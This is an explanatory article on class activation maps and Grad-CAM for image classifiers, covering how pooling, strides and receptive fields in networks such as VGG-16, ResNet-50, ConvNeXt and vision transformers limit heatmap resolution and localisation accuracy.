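# The resolution of class activation maps: how pooling and strides limit it, and how to localise more finely

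## Heatmaps that explain an image classifier

A class activation map is a heatmap that shows which parts of an image raised a classifier's score for one class, such as "tiger cat". It usually appears as a colour overlay on the photograph, with red where the support is strongest. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced the name, and its short form CAM, in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) extended the idea to a much wider range of networks in *Grad-CAM*, and dozens of variants followed. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 57 papers on such methods in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, and listed low spatial resolution as one of the recurring gaps in the group that includes Grad-CAM.

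People use these maps to check whether a classifier bases its answers on acceptable evidence. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search engine, and its accuracy on new test images was 82%. Its heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors and retrained the network, its accuracy rose to 90%. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, deliberately gave a small cat-or-automobile classifier a shortcut by placing a white square of 5×5 pixels in the top-left corner of every automobile picture used to train it. Accuracy was 98% on test images with the square and 63% on test images without it. On the images with the square, the peak of the Grad-CAM heatmap always fell inside it.

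A rough location was enough in both cases, a face in one and a corner in the other, but other questions need a finer one. Selvaraju and colleagues write that a Grad-CAM map can easily pick out a cat but is too coarse to show why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular, where the stripes might matter.

### From an image to class scores

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer has a set of filters, small grids of weights that the network learns in training. The layer slides each filter across its input, and at every position it multiplies the overlapping numbers and adds up the products. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives an example with a 3×3 input holding the numbers 0 to 8 and a 2×2 filter holding 0 to 3. At the top-left position the result is 0·0 + 1·1 + 3·2 + 4·3 = 19. The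 filter fits in four positions, so the output is a 2×2 grid.

That output is a feature map, and each position in it is a cell. A high value typically means that the feature the filter has learned to recognise is present at that spot, which is how the thesis *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) explains the term "feature map". If the input has several channels, the filter has a separate grid of weights for each and adds the results. A layer with 512 filters therefore produces 512 feature maps, which become the next layer's input channels.

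Training makes the channels useful jointly, as *Dive into Deep Learning* points out, so a feature such as an ear or a wheel may correspond to a combination of channels rather than a single one.

Two simpler operations come between the convolutions. ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces every negative value with zero. Pooling slides a window over each feature map and keeps only the largest value or the average. For example, max-pooling reduces a window holding 0, 1, 3 and 4 to 4. Pooling has no weights to learn. It usually makes the feature maps smaller, and it makes the network less sensitive to small shifts, since a strong response that moves by one cell often stays inside the same window.

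The classifier's convolutional and pooling layers form its backbone. Filters near the input typically respond to edges and blobs, and later ones build on them to respond to textures, parts and finally whole objects.

The classifier must then turn a stack of feature maps into one score per class. Older networks such as AlexNet and VGG unroll the maps into a long list and pass it through fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. *Network In Network* (Lin, Chen and Yan, 2013) proposed global average pooling instead, which reduces each feature map to its average. This step has no parameters to overfit, and it "sums out the spatial information". Some later networks, such as GoogLeNet, follow it with one linear layer, which computes each class score as a weighted sum of the averages. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities.

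### The gradient of a class score

The gradient of a class score is a list of slopes. Each slope is the rate at which the score would change if one input number changed slightly and the others stayed fixed.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a classifier simple enough to read directly. If the score were a plain weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would give the importance of its pixel. A deep network's score is far from a plain weighted sum, but close to a given image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it:

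$$S^c(I) \approx w^{\top} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S^c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Here $S^c$ is the score of class $c$, and $w$ is its gradient at that image. The approximation holds only for small changes to the pixels, so it may not accurately predict how the score would change if someone covered half the picture.

The score here is the one before softmax, since a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. Simonyan and colleagues give this reason for a related task, generating an image that maximises a class's score. Grad-CAM also uses the score before softmax.

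Backpropagation, which also trains the network, computes the gradient in one backward pass. It works layer by layer from the score towards the pixels and can stop at any layer. If it continues to the pixels, it gives one slope for each colour value of each pixel. These slopes form a pixel-level gradient map, which is detailed but tends to be noisy. If it stops at an inner layer, it gives one slope for every cell of every feature map in that layer.

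### CAM: exchanging two sums

CAM needs no gradients, only a network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value in row $i$ and column $j$ of feature map $k$ in the last convolutional layer, let $Z$ be the number of cells in that map, and let $w^c_k$ be the weight that connects channel $k$ to class $c$. Leaving out a constant bias term, the class score is

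$$S^c = \sum_k w^c_k \,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

The network averages over positions first and then adds up the channels. The order of two finite sums makes no difference to the result, so one may just as well add up the channels first:

$$S^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} M^c_{ij}, \qquad M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

The grid $M^c$ is the class activation map. The average of its cells is exactly the class score, so each cell shows how much its position contributes to the score. (Zhou and colleagues omit the $1/Z$ when pooling, which changes only the scale.)

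Each class has its own weights and so its own map. For a photograph of a domed building, Zhou and colleagues found that the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part, while the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part. A map that changes appropriately with the class is called class-discriminative.

The drawback is that CAM restricts the network's architecture. To apply it to VGG and AlexNet, Zhou and colleagues had to replace the fully connected layers with global average pooling and retrain. On ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, VGG's error rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. AlexNet's rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and adding two convolutional layers brought it down to 44.9%. The resulting heatmaps explain the retrained classifier, which is slightly different from the original.

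### Grad-CAM: channel weights from gradients

Grad-CAM leaves the network as it is. It takes the gradient of the class score with respect to the feature maps of a chosen layer and averages the slopes within each channel, which gives one weight per channel:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and applies ReLU:

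$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\Big)$$

The ReLU sets negative cells to zero because they are likely to belong to other classes in the picture. Selvaraju and colleagues drew boxes around the highlighted regions of ImageNet pictures and compared them with the objects' true positions. Without the ReLU, the error rose from about 60% to 75%.

What happens if Grad-CAM meets a network that CAM could also explain? With global average pooling and one linear layer at the end, every cell of channel $k$ enters the score with the same factor:

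$$\frac{\partial S^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{w^c_k}{Z} \quad\text{for all } i,j, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha^c_k = \frac{w^c_k}{Z}$$

The Grad-CAM map is then the CAM map divided by $Z$, with negative cells set to zero. The division has no visible effect because software rescales the map before displaying it.

When the network ends in fully connected layers, Grad-CAM no longer matches CAM. The slopes can then differ from cell to cell within one channel, and Grad-CAM averages out these differences, so the cells of its map need not add up to any particular value. Selvaraju and colleagues reasonably call the weights a "partial linearization" of the layers that follow. Grad-CAM works with more networks than CAM, but it loses CAM's exact breakdown of the class score.

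The method works for any output with a gradient, not just a class score. In one example, a network that answers questions about pictures is asked what colour a fire hydrant is. The map for "red" covers the red lower part of the hydrant, and the map for "yellow" covers its yellow cap.

### A worked example

Suppose that a backbone ends in just two channels on a 2×2 grid, and that for some photograph their values are

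$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 6 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both channels average 2. Let the weights for "cat" be 2 and −1. The cat score is 2·2 − 1·2 = 2, and the CAM map is

$$M^{\text{cat}} = 2A^1 - A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 2 \\ 4 & -6 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its four cells do average 2. Grad-CAM finds channel weights of 0.5 and −0.25, a quarter of the originals because there are four cells. After the weighted sum, the ReLU and division by the largest value, it gives

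$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.25 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The evidence for a cat is mostly at the top left. If the weights for "dog" are −1 and 1.5, the same feature maps give a dog score of 1 and a map whose largest value by far is at the bottom right.

A 2×2 grid is of little use on top of a photograph, so the next step is upsampling, which enlarges the map to the size of the image. The usual procedure is bilinear interpolation. It computes each new value as a weighted average of the nearest cells, up to four of them, with more weight for the closer ones. Enlarging the cat map to 4×4, the corners keep their values. The second value in the top row lies a quarter of the way from the left cell to the right one, so it is 0.75·1 + 0.25·0.25 ≈ 0.81. The full result, rounded, is

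$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.00 & 0.81 & 0.44 & 0.25 \\ 0.88 & 0.70 & 0.36 & 0.19 \\ 0.63 & 0.48 & 0.20 & 0.06 \\ 0.50 & 0.38 & 0.13 & 0.00 \end{pmatrix}$$

The enlarged map has sixteen different values instead of four, and they decrease gradually away from the top left. The enlargement calculated them from the original four alone, without using the photograph or the network again.

The last step is to colour the map and overlay it on the photograph. *Grad-CAM class activation visualization* (fchollet, 2020), example code for the software library Keras, shows the usual steps. The code scales the small map to whole numbers from 0 to 255 and looks up a colour for each on a scale from blue to red. It then enlarges the coloured grid to the size of the photograph, multiplies it by 0.4 so that the photograph remains visible, and adds the two together. The script's final image shows a soft red area over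 an elephant.

### Why the last convolutional layer

Grad-CAM works on any convolutional layer, and its map has the same grid as the layer the user picks. Users usually pick the last convolutional layer because it has the most class-specific features that still have spatial positions. Features become more class-specific with depth, but global average pooling removes spatial positions, and the fully connected layers after the backbone don't keep track of them.

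Selvaraju and colleagues checked this by computing maps for "tiger cat" at successive layers of VGG and AlexNet. The maps became steadily worse towards the input, where features are local and less informative about the class. In a 200-layer ResNet, maps from earlier stages with finer grids failed to pick out the right animal. The researchers judged these comparisons by eye on a few pictures. That is enough to justify using a late layer by default, but another method might still get something useful from an earlier one.

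Using the last convolutional layer by default limits the heatmap's resolution. In VGG, that layer has a grid of only 14×14 cells. The finished overlay hides this because it is smooth, has a value at every pixel, and has edges that seem to curve around the object. How many independent values does the overlay contain, and if another method produces more, do they come from the network's decision or from somewhere else?

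## How pooling and strides set the size of the map

For a photograph of 224×224 pixels (50,176 in total), a Grad-CAM overlay computed on VGG's last convolutional layer contains 196 independent values, one for each cell of the 14×14 grid. On ResNet-50, it contains 49. Simple arithmetic on the layers gives these numbers, as well as the area of the photograph that can affect each cell, which is much larger than the area the cell covers in the overlay.

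### Stride, cumulative stride and receptive field

Stride is the number of positions by which a filter or pooling window moves at each step. A window two values wide fits in seven places along a row of eight values when the stride is 1, and in four when the stride is 2. In two dimensions, a stride of 2 halves both width and height, leaving a quarter of the cells.

Networks usually add a border of zeros, called padding, so that a filter can also sit at the edge. For an input of width $n$, a filter of width $k$, a stride of $s$ and $p$ zeros on each side, the output has width

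$$\left\lfloor \frac{n + 2p - k}{s} \right\rfloor + 1$$

A 3×3 filter with stride 1 and one zero of padding on each side keeps a width of 224, since 224 + 2 − 3 + 1 = 224. A 2×2 pooling window with stride 2 and no padding reduces it to 112.

Strides multiply. After one layer with stride 2, neighbouring cells are 2 pixels apart in the photograph. After a second such layer they are 4 pixels apart. This distance is the cumulative stride $S_l$ after layer $l$:

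$$S_0 = 1, \qquad S_l = s_l \, S_{l-1}$$

The receptive field of a cell is the region of the image that can affect its value. Its width $r_l$ in pixels grows with each layer:

$$r_0 = 1, \qquad r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l - 1)\, S_{l-1}$$

The reason is that a filter of width $k_l$ covers $k_l$ neighbouring cells of the layer before. The first of them accounts for $r_{l-1}$ pixels, and each of the others extends the region by the distance between cells, $S_{l-1}$. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive an equivalent recursion that runs from the last layer back to the image, and solve it:

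$$r_L = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1) \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Three 3×3 layers with stride 1 have a receptive field of 7 pixels. If the first layer has a stride of 2 instead, the receptive field is 3 pixels wide after one layer, 7 after two and 11 after three. A stride of more than 1 enlarges the receptive field of every later layer. If a network's paths split and rejoin, its receptive field is that of the path with the largest one.

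### VGG-16 and ResNet-50 layer by layer

*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced VGG-16, which has thirteen 3×3 convolutional layers in five groups, with a 2×2 max-pool of stride 2 after each group. The layer conv5_3 is the third convolution of the fifth group and the last in the network. The convolutions all have stride 1, so only the pools shrink the grid. Four pools come before conv5_3, so an input 224 pixels wide gives a map 224/2⁴ = 14 cells wide at that layer. The fifth pool reduces the width to 7.

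ResNet-50, which He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, shrinks the grid mostly with strided convolutions. It begins with a 7×7 convolution and a 3×3 max-pool, both with stride 2. Four stages of convolutional blocks follow, named conv2_x to conv5_x. The last three stages each begin by halving the grid's height and width, which makes five halvings in all.

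The table gives the last layer of each network at each grid size, for a 224-pixel image.

| Grid | Pixels between cells | VGG-16 layer | Receptive field (pixels) | ResNet-50 layer | Receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224×224 | 1 | conv1_2 | 5 | none | – |
| 112×112 | 2 | conv2_2 | 14 | conv1 | 7 |
| 56×56 | 4 | conv3_3 | 40 | conv2_x | 35 |
| 28×28 | 8 | conv4_3 | 92 | conv3_x | 91 or 99 |
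| 14×14 | 16 | conv5_3 | 196 | conv4_x | 267 or 291 |
| 7×7 | 32 | fifth max-pool | 212 | conv5_x | 427 or 483 |

Implementations of ResNet-50 place the strides differently, which gives its later stages two possible receptive fields. If the halving happens before the first 3×3 convolution of a stage, that convolution works on widely spaced cells, and the final field is 483 pixels wide. Araujo and colleagues list this figure for the version in TF-Slim, a library of image classifiers. If the 3×3 convolution itself has the stride, as *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2022) describes, the recursion gives 427 pixels. The grid is 7×7 in both versions.

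### A practical trap in VGG

Users of Grad-CAM software must name a layer, and with VGG they can easily pick the wrong one by choosing the last layer of the backbone, which is a pooling layer. *Advanced Explainable AI for computer vision*, the guide to the Python library pytorch-grad-cam, lists `model.features[-1]` among the common choices for VGG. In the standard PyTorch version of VGG-16, that expression selects the fifth max-pool. The map then has 7×7 cells, half as many in each direction as a map from the last convolutional layer, and the smooth overlay hides the mistake.

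Counting layers can lead to the same error. The instructions for one Grad-CAM program, reproduced on ecosyste.ms, give layer 30 as the default and identify it as relu5_3, the ReLU directly after conv5_3. This is correct because the program is in Lua, which counts from 1, and the thirteen convolutions, thirteen ReLUs and four pools up to that point make 30 layers. Python counts from 0, so in Python layer 30 is the fifth max-pool and relu5_3 is layer 29.

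A weakness of the 14×14 map is that it includes values that may have had no effect on the class score. The fifth pool passes on only the largest value in each 2×2 window, so in any one channel at most about a quarter of the cells at conv5_3 affect the score of a given photograph. Grad-CAM nevertheless multiplies the whole channel by a single weight, so the other cells contribute to the map too. The position of the largest value within its window does still show where the evidence was.

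### Spacing and receptive field are separate limits

The overlay draws each conv5_3 cell over a 16×16 tile of the photograph, but the cell's value can depend on a region 196 pixels wide, which covers most of the photograph. The receptive fields of neighbouring cells start 16 pixels apart, so they share 180 of their 196 columns.

The cumulative stride and the receptive field can change almost independently. From conv5_1 to conv5_3 the receptive field grows from 132 to 196 pixels while the grid stays at 14×14. The fifth pool then doubles the cumulative stride but widens the receptive field by only 16 pixels. The contrast is even greater across networks. Araujo and colleagues computed receptive fields from 195 pixels for AlexNet to 3,039 pixels for Inception-ResNet-v2, a much deeper network from 2016, yet every network in their table has a cumulative stride of 32.

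A finer grid would not by itself make each value more local. Removing a late stride from a network, while leaving the layers before it unchanged, would give the map more cells, but each cell would still draw on a wide area of the image. Bilinear interpolation changes neither the number of cells the network computes nor the area each one draws on.

In ResNet-50 the receptive fields are wider than the image, so almost any pixel can affect any of the 49 cells. Something at the bottom right of the image could, in principle, cause a red cell in the top-left corner of the overlay.

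Simply stretching the map over the photograph can also shift it by half a cell, because the centres of the receptive fields don't always lie in the middle of the tiles. At conv5_3 they do, at 7.5, 23.5, 39.5 pixels and so on in 16-pixel tiles. In ResNet-50, by the same formula from Araujo and colleagues, the centres lie close to pixels 0, 32, 64 and so on up to 192, while the middles of the tiles are at about 16, 48, 80 and so on.

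### The effective receptive field

Almost any pixel can affect any cell of ResNet-50's last layer, since the recursion counts a pixel as part of the receptive field however weak its effect. The network's heatmaps still pick out objects because pixels near the centre of the field affect the cell far more than those at the edge. More paths lead from the central pixels through the layers to the cell.

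Take a single row of pixels and three layers with filters of width 3. The receptive field has seven pixels, and the number of routes from each of them to the cell is

$$1,\; 3,\; 6,\; 7,\; 6,\; 3,\; 1$$

If all the weights are equal, the middle pixel has seven times as much effect as the outermost ones. In two dimensions the numbers multiply, so there are 49 routes from the central pixel and one from each corner.

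Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, worked out what happens as more layers accumulate. The profile approaches a bell curve. For $n$ layers with equal weights, stride 1 and filters of width $k$, its standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n\,(k^2 - 1)}{12}}$$

The full receptive field has a width of $n(k-1) + 1$. With 3×3 filters and 20 layers, the standard deviation is 3.7 pixels in a field 41 pixels wide. With 80 layers it is 7.3 pixels in a field of 161. The full field grows in proportion to $n$ and the influential centre only in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, so the centre's share shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Luo and colleagues call this central region the effective receptive field. (Simonyan and Zisserman use the same phrase for the full region.)

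The result is exact for layers with equal weights and no ReLU. For random weights, a similar argument applies to the variance of the gradient, and extending it to ReLU takes more simplifying assumptions. Trained networks are very different from these cases, so the measurements are important.

To measure the effective receptive field, Luo and colleagues set the gradient to 1 at the central cell of the last layer and to 0 everywhere else, then backpropagated it to the pixels. The gradient at each pixel measures that pixel's effect on the central cell. In artificial networks of increasing depth, the size of the effective receptive field scaled as the number of layers to the power 0.56, and its share of the full receptive field scaled as the number of layers to the power −0.43. The theory predicts powers of 0.5 and −0.5.

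They also measured how training changed the effective fields of two networks. The first was a ResNet that classified the 32×32 pictures of the CIFAR-10 collection with 89% accuracy. It had no pooling or strides, and its full receptive field was 74 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the pictures. Its effective field grew considerably during training but still did not fill the picture. The second network labelled the pixels of street scenes. Its full receptive field was 505 pixels wide, while its effective field grew from about 100 pixels in diameter to nearly 150 during training. A circle 150 pixels in diameter covers about 7% of a 505-pixel square.

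Neither of these is an ImageNet classifier, so the figure of 150 pixels does not carry over to VGG-16 or ResNet-50. The effect probably does, because it results from stacking local filters, and both of those networks do this. It also explains fairly well why a map can locate an object even when the full receptive fields cover the whole image, since each cell responds mostly to the pixels around its centre.

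A cell depends mostly on the area around the centre of its receptive field, but that area is still wide. The street-scene network halved the resolution four times, giving it a cumulative stride of 16, like VGG at conv5_3. After training, its effective receptive field was about nine times as wide as the distance between neighbouring cells. Luo and colleagues also found that strides enlarge the effective field and that shortcuts like those in ResNet shrink it. The size therefore depends on the architecture as well as on training, and is best measured for each classifier.

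### Why designers reduce the resolution

The most obvious reason to shrink the grid is to reduce computation. The number of multiplications in a convolutional layer is the number of output positions times the filter area times the number of input channels times the number of output channels. Halving the width and height divides the number of positions by four. He and colleagues double the number of filters whenever they halve the grid, which multiplies the product of input and output channels by four and keeps the number of multiplications per layer constant. In ResNet-50, a 3×3 layer on the 56×56 grid with 64 channels needs 56·56·9·64·64 multiplications, or about 116 million. A 3×3 layer on the 7×7 grid with 512 channels needs the same number.

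If that second layer ran at the full 224×224 resolution, it would need 118 billion multiplications, compared with the 3.8 billion that He and colleagues count for the whole network. Designers have generally preferred to compute many kinds of features at few positions, which suits a classifier that has to distinguish 1,000 classes but doesn't need exact positions.

Memory grows in the same way. Doubling a feature map's width and height quadruples the memory it needs, as Yu, Koltun and Funkhouser (2017) point out in *Dilated Residual Networks*. They judged that the hardware of the time could not run a network at full resolution throughout. The last layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels, so at four bytes per value, its output for one photograph takes about 0.4 megabytes on a 7×7 grid and would take 411 megabytes at 224×224. Kaiming He and colleagues trained on 256 photographs at a time, so at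 224×224 this layer's output alone would have needed about 105 gigabytes.

Strides also give each cell more context. The receptive field of VGG-16's thirteen convolutional layers is 196 pixels wide, but would be only 27 without the pools. A region 27 pixels wide might contain a cat's ear but rarely the whole cat, and the surroundings often help to identify an ambiguous detail. Yu and colleagues consider this loss of context unacceptable, even for the sake of higher resolution. Their network avoids it with dilation, which spaces out a filter's weights so that the filter covers a wider area on a finer grid.

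It is harder to say how much a classifier gains from a wide receptive field. Araujo and colleagues plotted the ImageNet accuracy of well-known networks against receptive field size and found that accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of the size. The networks with larger fields were usually also deeper and newer, so Araujo and colleagues only conjecture that a large field is necessary, and they add that it is certainly not sufficient.

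Finally, pooling helps a classifier tolerate small shifts, so that it can still output "cat" if the cat moves by a pixel. But it does this by discarding the position of a response within each window, which a precise heatmap would need. The tolerance is only partial because a shift can also move a response into the next window. Shift tolerance is probably a weaker reason for shrinking the map in ResNet, where most of the reduction comes from strided convolutions. These skip every second row and column, so any tolerance has to come from the learned weights.

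### ConvNeXt

ConvNeXt, a newer network, uses the same sequence of grids as ResNet. Liu and colleagues built it in 2022 by modernising ResNet step by step. They changed the training procedure, the proportions of the stages, the size of the filters and much else, and raised accuracy on ImageNet from 76.1% to 82.0% with a similar amount of computation. ConvNeXt-T, the version closest in size to ResNet-50, still has grids of 56×56, 28×28, 14×14 and 7×7.

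ConvNeXt shrinks the image differently from ResNet-50. Its first layer uses a 4×4 filter with stride 4, which cuts the photograph into non-overlapping squares of 4×4 pixels. Separate 2×2 convolutions with stride 2 then halve the grid's width and height between stages. Inside the stages, ConvNeXt uses 7×7 filters where ResNet uses 3×3. The recursion gives a receptive field of 1,688 pixels for the last layer, more than seven times the width of the image and about four times that of ResNet-50. Although ConvNeXt is much more accurate, a CAM-style map from it still has 49 cells.

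The early reduction seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. Liu and colleagues explain that natural images are highly redundant because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. When they replaced ResNet's overlapping 7×7 filter and max-pool with the 4×4 squares, accuracy went from 79.4% to 79.5%, which is within the variation between training runs. *E-ConvNeXt* (2025), on a lighter relative of ConvNeXt, reports a small loss. A ResNet-style first stage raised accuracy by 0.5 percentage points, and combining it with the squares added another 0.1. The change also added 0.5 billion operations to a network that needs about 2 billion in total, so the extra computation may account for some of the gain.

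Liu and colleagues also trained a version of ConvNeXt that stays at 14×14 cells from the first layer to the last. The medium-sized version reached 82.0% accuracy, compared with 83.8% for the standard design, which has nearly the same number of weights and uses slightly less computation. The two arrange their layers differently, so the grid may not be the only cause. Still, the result suggests that having four times as many cells in the final layer can reduce a classifier's accuracy somewhat if its computation stays about the same.

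A larger input image also gives a finer grid. At 384×384 pixels, ConvNeXt ends in 12×12 cells instead of 7×7. The medium version then needs 45.0 billion operations instead of 15.4 billion, so the number of cells and the computation both grow by a factor of 2.9.

### Vision transformers

The vision transformer, or ViT (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020, *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*), largely does without convolution. It cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers with one learned linear step, and processes the lists with attention. An attention layer gives every patch a weighted mixture of information from all patches.

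An image of height $H$ and width $W$ splits into $N = HW/P^2$ patches of side $P$. For 224-pixel images and 16-pixel patches, $N$ is 196, a grid of 14×14. The patch step is the same calculation as a convolution with a 16×16 filter and a stride of 16. ViT therefore reaches in its first layer the 16-pixel spacing that VGG reaches after four pools, and the grid stays at 14×14 through all the remaining layers.

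In a ViT, the receptive field covers the whole image after the first attention layer. Nothing in the architecture makes nearby patches more influential than distant ones, so the argument about counting routes through local filters does not apply. Any locality in a ViT's cells must come from training and from the connections that carry each patch's own information forward.

In the ViT, Dosovitskiy and colleagues add an extra position, the class token, to the list of patches and compute the class scores from it alone. The 196 patch positions at the output of the last layer therefore don't affect the scores, so their gradients are zero. Grad-CAM has to use an earlier point, such as the input to the last attention layer, where the patches can still affect the class token.

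Smaller patches would give a finer map, but attention compares every patch with every other, so the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of patches. With 16-pixel patches there are about 38,000 pairs. With 8-pixel patches there are 784 patches and about 615,000 pairs, 16 times as many. Treating every pixel as a patch would give 2.5 billion pairs.

Spacings of this size remain common. Couairon, Chambon and colleagues (2025) note in *JAFAR* that foundation vision encoders, large networks trained once and reused for many tasks, typically reduce the resolution by a factor of 14 to 16. A 448×448-pixel image becomes a grid of 32×32 cells with 14-pixel patches, or 28×28 with 16-pixel patches.

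## What a coarse map can and cannot locate

Enlarging a ResNet-50 map from 7×7 cells to 224×224 pixels adds no information about the photograph. Interpolation only averages values from the 49 cells, so two photographs with the same cell values get the same heatmap, even if they differ. Yu and colleagues point out that a 7×7 grid is too small to convey the spatial structure of a scene, whereas people can make out a scene from a 28×28 thumbnail.

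### Position and separation

The enlarged map always peaks at the centre of a cell, because an average of neighbouring values can't exceed the largest of them. On a 32-pixel grid, the peak therefore has only 49 possible positions. If the evidence lies halfway between two cell centres, the peak is 16 pixels off along that axis. If it lies where four cells meet, the peak is 16 pixels off along both axes, or about 23 pixels diagonally. For an object at a random position, the average error is 8 pixels per axis, assuming that the nearest cell responds most strongly. VGG's 16-pixel grid halves these errors.

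Two peaks in the same row need a lower cell between them, so they are at least 64 pixels apart. If two neighbouring cells both have high values, interpolation joins them into one blob. (Cells that touch only at a corner can form separate peaks about 45 pixels apart, as long as the other two cells at that corner are low.)

Whether two objects produce two peaks also depends on where they fall on the grid. If each object activates only the cell it lies in, two objects 64 pixels apart along a row always have an inactive cell between them. At 48 pixels apart, they have one in half of all positions, and at 32 pixels, they never have one. In practice, an object usually activates several cells, so two objects often need to be farther apart to produce two peaks.

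### The size of the marked region

To turn a heatmap into a box, Zhou and colleagues keep everything above 20% of the map's maximum and draw a box around the largest connected region. The usual measure of how well such a box fits an object is intersection over union, or IoU. It is the area that two regions share, divided by the area that they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

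IoU ranges from 0 for regions that don't overlap to 1 for identical regions. By a common standard, a box counts as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5.

Take an object of 20×20 pixels centred on one cell, and suppose that this cell has the value 1 and all others are 0. If the cells are $s$ pixels apart, the enlarged map at a horizontal distance $x$ and a vertical distance $y$ from the centre has the value

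$$\left(1 - \frac{|x|}{s}\right)\left(1 - \frac{|y|}{s}\right)$$

as long as both distances are less than $s$. Directly to the left or right of the centre, this falls to a threshold $t$ at a distance of $s(1-t)$. The box therefore has a width of

$$w = 2s(1-t)$$

With 32-pixel spacing and a threshold of 20%, the box is 51.2 pixels wide. It contains the whole object, so the IoU is the object's area divided by the box's area, 400/2,621, or about 0.15. With 16-pixel spacing the box is 25.6 pixels wide and the IoU rises to 400/655, or about 0.61, which changes the result from a clear miss to a hit.

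| Spacing (pixels) | Enlargement | Threshold | Box width (pixels) | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | bilinear | 20% | 51 | 0.15 |
| 32 | bilinear | 50% | 32 | 0.39 |
| 32 | bilinear | 68.75% | 20 | 1.00 |
| 32 | copy each cell to its tile | any | 32 | 0.39 |
| 16 | bilinear | 20% | 26 | 0.61 |

The formula does not include the object's size, so an object 5 pixels wide that activates the same single cell also gets a 51-pixel box. A threshold of 68.75% fits the 20-pixel object exactly but would be wrong for any other size. For objects smaller than a grid cell, the threshold and the interpolation determine the size of the marked region.

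The coarse grid affects large objects much less. If an object 160 pixels wide exactly covers 5×5 cells and activates them all equally, the box is 179 pixels wide and the IoU is 0.80. *Region-CAM* (Cai and Abhayaratne, 2025) reports that existing maps highlight too much background around small objects, which fits this calculation. It also reports that the maps cover large objects incompletely. The grid probably doesn't cause this, since class activation maps tend to highlight the most distinctive part of an object, such as an animal's head.

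A comparison by Zhou and colleagues suggests that a coarse grid worsens localisation on real photographs. They tested GoogLeNet with its original 7×7 grid and a modified version with a 14×14 grid. The modified version had a higher classification error (35.0% against 31.9%) but a lower localisation error (56.4% against 60.1%), even though localisation error counts a photograph as wrong if either the class or the box is wrong. They attribute the original's poorer boxes to its 7×7 grid. The modified network also lacked several of the original layers and had a new one, so the grid may not account for the whole difference.

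### Sliding an object across a cell boundary

Suppose the 20-pixel object slides right, one pixel at a time, from the centre of cell A to the centre of cell B, 32 pixels away. In the simplest case, the response shifts from A to B in proportion to the distance the object has moved.

| Object's position (pixels) | Cell A | Cell B | Position of peak (pixels) | Box width (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
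| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 51 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 70 |
| 15 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0 | 82 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.50 | flat from 0 to 32 | 83 |
| 17 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 32 | 82 |
| 24 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 32 | 70 |
| 32 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 32 | 51 |

The peak stays still for 15 steps and then jumps 32 pixels within two steps. The box grows and then shrinks, although the object stays the same size. The exact position can still be calculated from the two cell values. Multiplying each cell's position by its value and adding the results gives 8 when the object is at 8, and 15 when it is at 15. Using only the peak or the box loses this information.

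Real networks are less orderly because of aliasing. When a pattern has finer detail than the spacing of the samples, the samples depend on how the pattern lines up with them. For example, max-pooling the row 0 0 1 1 0 0 in pairs gives 0 1 0. Shifting the row by one position to 0 0 0 1 1 0 gives 0 1 1, so the response is twice as wide. A layer that skips every second value can lose a response. It turns 0 0 1 0 0 0 into 0 1 0, but 0 0 0 1 0 0 into 0 0 0. Overlapping filters reduce these effects because each input value usually affects several outputs.

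ResNet-50 halves the grid five times, so a shifted image lines up with the final grid in the same way only every 32 pixels. If the whole scene shifts by exactly 32 pixels, the map shifts by one cell and is otherwise unchanged, apart from border effects. A smaller shift can change the strength and shape of the highlighted area as well as its position.

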